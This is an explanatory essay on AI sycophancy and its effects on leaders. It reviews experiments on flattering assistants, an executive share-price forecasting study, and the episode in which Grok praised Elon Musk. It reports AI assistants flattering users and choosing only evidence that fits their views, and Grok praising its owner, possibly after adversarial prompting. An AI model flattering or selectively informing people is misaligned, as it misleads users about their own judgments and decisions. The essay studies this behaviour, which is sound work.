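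### How both results can be true

In both studies, people who heard more approval stayed closer to their original view than people who heard less. Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no advice.

A third study included a neutral assistant, which presented several points of view without taking sides. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks, most of whom regularly discussed personal matters with an AI. Those with a sycophantic assistant felt more certain of their views than those whose assistant challenged them, but not clearly more certain than those with the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, talking to a sycophantic assistant about a conflict did not make people blame the other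 person more than talking to a neutral one did. Much of the effect that Cheng and colleagues measured may therefore have come from the disapproving model changing people's minds. But if people take neutrality as approval, the neutral assistant may also have been mildly sycophantic in effect.

The subject of the advice probably matters too, because an assistant has useful information about only some subjects. Suppose two people are estimating a number, and one thinks it is 70 while the other thinks it is 30. The assistant has evidence that the number is 50, but shifts its answer towards each user's estimate. Each user then settles halfway between their own estimate and the assistant's answer.

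| Shading towards the user | Answers the two users hear | Final estimates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 and 50 | 60 and 40 | 20 |
| 5 | 55 and 45 | 62.5 and 37.5 | 25 |
| 20 | 70 and 30 | 70 and 30 | 40 |
| 30 | 80 and 20 | 75 and 25 | 50 |

With a little flattery, users still end up closer together than they would without advice. At 20, the flattery exactly cancels the effect of the information, much as it did with Conlon and Schwardmann's second assistant. Above 20, users end up further apart than they would be without advice.

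Users who expect flattery can also discount it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that their participants did this, based on the finding that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their original leanings than people who used it less. This is only weak evidence, because frequent users may differ in other ways too.

In a quarrel, the assistant has heard only the user's side and has no independent evidence of what happened. In the example, it starts from 70 instead of 50, and any shading toward the user's view pushes the user further out. It could still suggest how the other person might see things, but the approving replies often didn't.

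An assistant can even mislead people with accurate information if it chooses only what fits their views. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) studied this with a puzzle in which people try to work out the rule behind sequences of numbers. Suppose the rule is "any rising numbers" and you guess "even numbers that go up by two". If an assistant offers 8, 10, 12 as another example, it is correct, but you will never discover your mistake from examples like that. Among 105 people who used an ordinary GPT model, confidence rose by 5.4 points on average between the first round and the third.

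A manager might therefore get useful help from an AI assistant with a sales forecast, where it knows something about exchange rates, but poor help with whether it was fair to shout at the analyst. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery could do more damage in politics and personal conflicts than in the decisions they tested.

### Executives forecasting a share price

These experiments recruited members of the public, but Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, tested nearly 300 managers and executives. Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, describes the procedure. Participants saw a chart of recent share prices for Nvidia, a chip-maker whose stock had risen steeply, and privately forecast what the price would be in a month. Half then asked ChatGPT about the stock, while the others discussed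 it in small groups. Afterward, everyone made a second forecast.

The executives who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while those who talked to their peers lowered theirs by about $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while the peer groups' second forecasts proved more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to include decimals in their forecasts, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

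The experiment is reasonable evidence that ChatGPT made these executives more optimistic about Nvidia's stock. The evidence that it made their forecasts less accurate is weaker than the number of participants suggests, because they were all forecasting the price of the same stock on the same day. The price evidently ended up below what most of them expected, so anything that made people more cautious also made them more accurate. If the shares had risen sharply that month, the same conversations with ChatGPT would have looked like good advice.

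Flattery may explain little of the rise in the executives' forecasts. An assistant that agreed with its users would encourage pessimists as well as optimists, so their forecasts would spread out. The average would rise only if most users had told it they expected the price to go up. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT extrapolated from a rising price. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models give too much weight to recent trends when they forecast share prices, and are too optimistic overall. The version of ChatGPT in the experiment also had no current market data. Çelebi lists several other explanations, including that executives were impressed by detailed, confident answers and that people in a group don't want to look naive in front of their peers.

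Park and colleagues linked overconfidence in chief executives to flattery from colleagues, but the overconfidence of executives who consulted ChatGPT could instead have come from the impressive amount of detail it gave them. A better test of flattery would cover many stocks and vary whether executives told ChatGPT their own forecast before asking for its opinion. It would also include junior staff, because a study of executives alone can't show whether ChatGPT misleads them more than it misleads other people.

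### Leaders who use chatbots

Public evidence that leaders take advice from chatbots is mostly anecdotal. In August 2025, Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson said he often used ChatGPT and a French rival, Le Chat, for a second opinion. Earlier that year, *New Scientist* obtained the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, who had asked it why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Questions like Kyle's give a chatbot no opinion to agree with. Asking for a second opinion is riskier if leaders reveal their own view, because the chatbot may simply agree with it. Neither case shows whether a chatbot's answer changed a decision.

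Leaders can also misjudge AI itself. In May 2026, Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, wrote that chief executives are "uniquely prone to AI psychosis", according to Fortune (2026). He argued that they are too far from the work, so when they try an AI agent and see it succeed, they often don't consider "the next 10 or 20 things" that have to happen before it gives dependable results. For example, a chief executive might watch an agent draft a contract in a minute but not see a lawyer spend the afternoon correcting it.

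Levie's argument is about distance, not flattery. The chief executive would make the same mistake with an assistant that never flattered anyone, as long as nobody mentioned the lawyer's afternoon. The claim is an opinion, but researchers could easily test it by asking executives and engineers to predict how long the same AI project will take and comparing their predictions with the actual time.

Employees can widen the distance. Fortune had reported a month earlier that an employee of a large company told Levie it measured staff's use of AI by counting tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. Employees responded by setting agents to do "useless tasks", which would give the company's leaders figures that suggested enthusiasm. The story is second-hand, but it resembles the harvest reports of the Great Leap Forward, in which a target from above led people to produce the numbers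 that leaders wanted to see.

### Grok's praise for Elon Musk

In November 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to praise Musk on the social network X. According to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*, it called him the "undisputed pinnacle of holistic fitness" and said he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. Many of the posts later disappeared.

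Musk said users had manipulated Grok through "adversarial prompting", which means wording a question to trick a model into giving an answer it shouldn't. eWeek's *Elon Musk Tops Every Grok Matchup, No Matter the Prompt* (2025) partly supports him, citing a report that users were baiting Grok with increasingly absurd questions. But The Daily Beast points out that many of the prompts were open-ended and that Grok seemed to praise Musk without encouragement.

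Grok was praising Musk to other people, so the episode is closer to the earlier example of the analyst whose assistant defends the chief executive's forecast than to a leader asking an assistant for advice. General deference to rich and famous people explains it poorly, because Grok also ranked Musk above Tom Cruise and the boxer Mike Tyson. Something specific to Musk is more likely, such as an instruction from xAI or many admiring posts in the training data, but the press reports don't establish which. If a company's chatbot did favour its owner, anyone who used it to check the owner's plans, including the owner, would get a biased answer.

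### Private criticism from a machine

AI could also help leaders hear more criticism. An assistant has no career to protect, so a chief executive can ask it what is wrong with a plan without any subordinate having to take a risk. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, argue that asking an AI for feedback has no social consequences, whereas asking colleagues can make a person look unsure of themselves. They expect this to matter most to highly skilled people, who worry more about appearing confident.

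A mildly sycophantic assistant may be more critical of a leader's plans than the leader's staff are. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, about 38 per cent of the considerations the ordinary assistant raised went against the user's leaning. Suppose only 10 per cent of what staff tell a chief executive about a plan is critical, compared with half of what colleagues tell a trainee. The same assistant would then be more critical than the chief executive's staff but less critical than the trainee's colleagues. Nobody has measured these shares in a real company, so this is only a possibility.

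Leaders also have to ask for criticism, and people don't always ask even when it is free and private. Riedl and Bogert studied Lichess, a chess website where players can have a computer analyse any game they have finished. The program points out every bad move, whoever made it. Players asked for an analysis after 21 per cent of their wins but only 11 per cent of their losses, although they could have learned more from the losses.

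Riedl and Bogert attribute the difference mainly to motivation. When they adjusted for signs of motivation, such as how often someone had been playing, the preference for analysing wins disappeared. Stronger players were also more willing to look at their defeats. Removing the embarrassment of asking was evidently not enough to make most players study their mistakes, but those who badly wanted to improve studied them more often.

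It is unclear whether people accept criticism more readily from a machine. When Cheng and colleagues labelled the same replies as human or AI, the label did not clearly change how much disapproving replies shifted people's view of a quarrel. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025), people found help they had requested more threatening to their self-image when it came from an AI than when it came from a person. Unrequested help from an AI was even more threatening. This counts against software that interrupts a manager to point out a mistake, though an offer of help is milder than criticism.

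People also seem to like candid assistants less. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people each discuss three political questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of four versions of the same model. One version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, this version was accurate 82 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the model with no special instructions. But participants in the discussions found the candid version less respectful, satisfying and trustworthy than the ordinary model.

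They weren't more likely to change their opinions either, although more of them became less confident. In a second experiment, 198 people used the same versions for feedback on emails they had drafted, and the quality of the final emails didn't clearly differ. This may reflect the task more than the effect of candour, since a complaint about the wrong headphones leaves little room for serious error.

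Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant without saying which was which, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic assistant slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both results could hold if people like roughly the amount of flattery assistants already give them, and would dislike much less but don't want much more.

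Leaders can override this preference by instructing an assistant to challenge them, but this takes the same resolve that Machiavelli's prince needed to show anger when his advisers held back the truth. A leader who keeps the default settings may also become less inclined to consult anyone else. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, with 592 people, those who had discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic assistant felt more strongly that they had already talked it through enough than those who had used a neutral one. The effect was small and concerned friends and family, but a chief executive who felt the same after talking to an assistant might not consult the finance team.

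The finance team may know things that the assistant doesn't. If the chief executive uploads the sales forecast, a good assistant can notice that it uses last year's exchange rate. But it can't warn that the largest customer is about to leave if the only person who knows is a sales manager who is still afraid to say so.
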